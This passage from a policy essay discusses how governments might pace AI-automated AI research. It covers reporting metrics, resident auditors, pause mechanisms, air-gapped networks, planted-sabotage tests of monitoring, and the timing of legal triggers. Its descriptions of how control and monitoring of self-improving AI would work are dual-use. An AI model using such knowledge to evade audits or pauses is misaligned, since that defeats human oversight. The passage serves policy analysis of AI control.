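Chan and colleagues would not withhold money from general AI, but they want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies and to prepare limits that can take effect when the evidence justifies them.

Developers would report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. Some, such as how much research depends on compute or long training runs, would help estimate how likely an explosion is. Others, such as AI's share of research contributions and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, would help detect its start. Companies would also have to explain how they decide to give AI a larger role in research and how they supervise it.

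Governments could go further and require independent evaluators to test a system before its developer uses it internally, or place auditors inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and to the federal office that supervises national banks. An on-site inspector can notice a change in the research within days, and would depend less than METR did on evidence the company chooses.

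The limits on pace could take several forms:

- A developer might have to show that it can monitor its automated research before expanding it.
- A rule could cap how much capabilities may rise within a given period.
- Data-centre operators and AI companies could agree in advance on a way to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else.
- The riskiest systems might have to run on networks with no outside connection.

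Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare all this early because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking. They also accept that delay has drawbacks and that a government could abuse these powers.

The plan addresses the lack of understanding more directly than a funding cut would, because it produces the missing data. It also leaves medical and other uses of AI alone. But Chan and colleagues don't say what evidence should trigger the limits or how strict the limits should be, so a government could collect reports for years without acting on them.

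### What the developers propose

By August 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fist and Khan. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to do so now.

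In September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. The other two steps depend on agreement with rivals.

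OpenAI made its own proposals that month. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours a mixture of continued development and coordinated slowdowns, with progress as fast as "confidence in safety allows". He thinks AI companies' voluntary safety policies may eventually have to become widely mandated standards. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reports that OpenAI also called for clear criteria for when developers should slow or stop work on new models. According to Business Today, the company wrote of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

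These statements make it harder to dismiss restrictions as a product of outsiders' fears. But a promise to slow down when necessary means little until someone defines when that is, and the companies are still speeding up the work they want to be able to slow. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

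In *Beneficial Precaution*, Rubin asks what policymakers should do when specialists disagree about a coming catastrophe in a field that outsiders can't follow. Fist and Khan, who call the word "pacing" vague and try to make it more definite, would begin with measures that do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated, such as transparency, technology to verify agreements and better defences against cyberattacks. They argue that without such preparation, frightened politicians might pass something much cruder, such as the proposed ban on data centres. But their goal of extending America's lead in AI to gain time fits badly with the rest, because, as one reader objected, it could mean speeding up the research they might need to slow.

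### When "not yet" becomes "too late"

In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt argued that there would never be a politically feasible time to ban general AI. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that general AI is close. In their view, no government would restrict such a useful technology before that moment. Afterwards, the benefits would be too obvious to give up, and negotiators would move more slowly than developers. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on a restriction before the moment arrives and applying it once it does.

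Passing a law in advance could save a lot of time. Suppose developers report every three months, an outside assessment takes eleven weeks, as METR's did, and a legislature then needs a year to pass a law. The whole process would take about 17.5 months. In Chan and colleagues' fast scenario, AI does all the research and efficiency first doubles after 4.5 months, so progress by then would be well over ten times as fast as at the start. If the law already existed and a regulator could apply it within a month, the process would take about 6.5 months, and progress would be only about one and a half times as fast as at the start.

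Under the slower assumptions described earlier, reaching a tenfold pace would take more than five years, which would give the legislature time to act. But nobody yet knows which assumptions are right. People who call restrictions premature are relying on the slower assumptions, unless they also support a law that can take effect quickly.

Such a law has to be triggered before AI can do all the research. If governments waited for Ball's strong recursion, AI would already be designing its successors by the time they acted. Outsiders must also be able to check the evidence, which rules out Claude's ratings of its own share of Anthropic's research. The trigger also needs a definite consequence. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace calls for better security and monitoring but does not commit the company to slow down.

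A trigger based on the strength of the feedback would track the danger most closely. Auditors could compare successive models and act if each one sped up research more than the last one did. But METR's estimate for Anthropic has far too wide a margin of error for such a test, so measurements would have to improve a lot first.

Until then, a government could use cruder triggers that do not require it to understand the loop. It could stop a developer from expanding automated research if auditors planted sabotage in a copy of the developer's systems and the staff missed too much of it. It could also require human approval before each new model takes over research from the last, which would set a minimum time for each cycle. Luuk, who works for the drug company Pfizer, simulated a similar check. When ten out of 100 steps in a digital task needed slow authorisation, a highly intelligent agent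 went from being 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one to 2.8 times as fast. Luuk chose the length of the delays, so the simulation shows only that such checks can slow a very capable system more than an ordinary one.

Crude triggers will produce false alarms, so their consequences should be limited at first. A law might halt any expansion of automated research for three months, then let the halt lapse unless auditors found that the problem remained. A developer halted by mistake would then lose one quarter's progress. Ball already supports the audits this would require, but he and others who say "not yet" would still have to agree in advance to what happens when the auditors find a problem.
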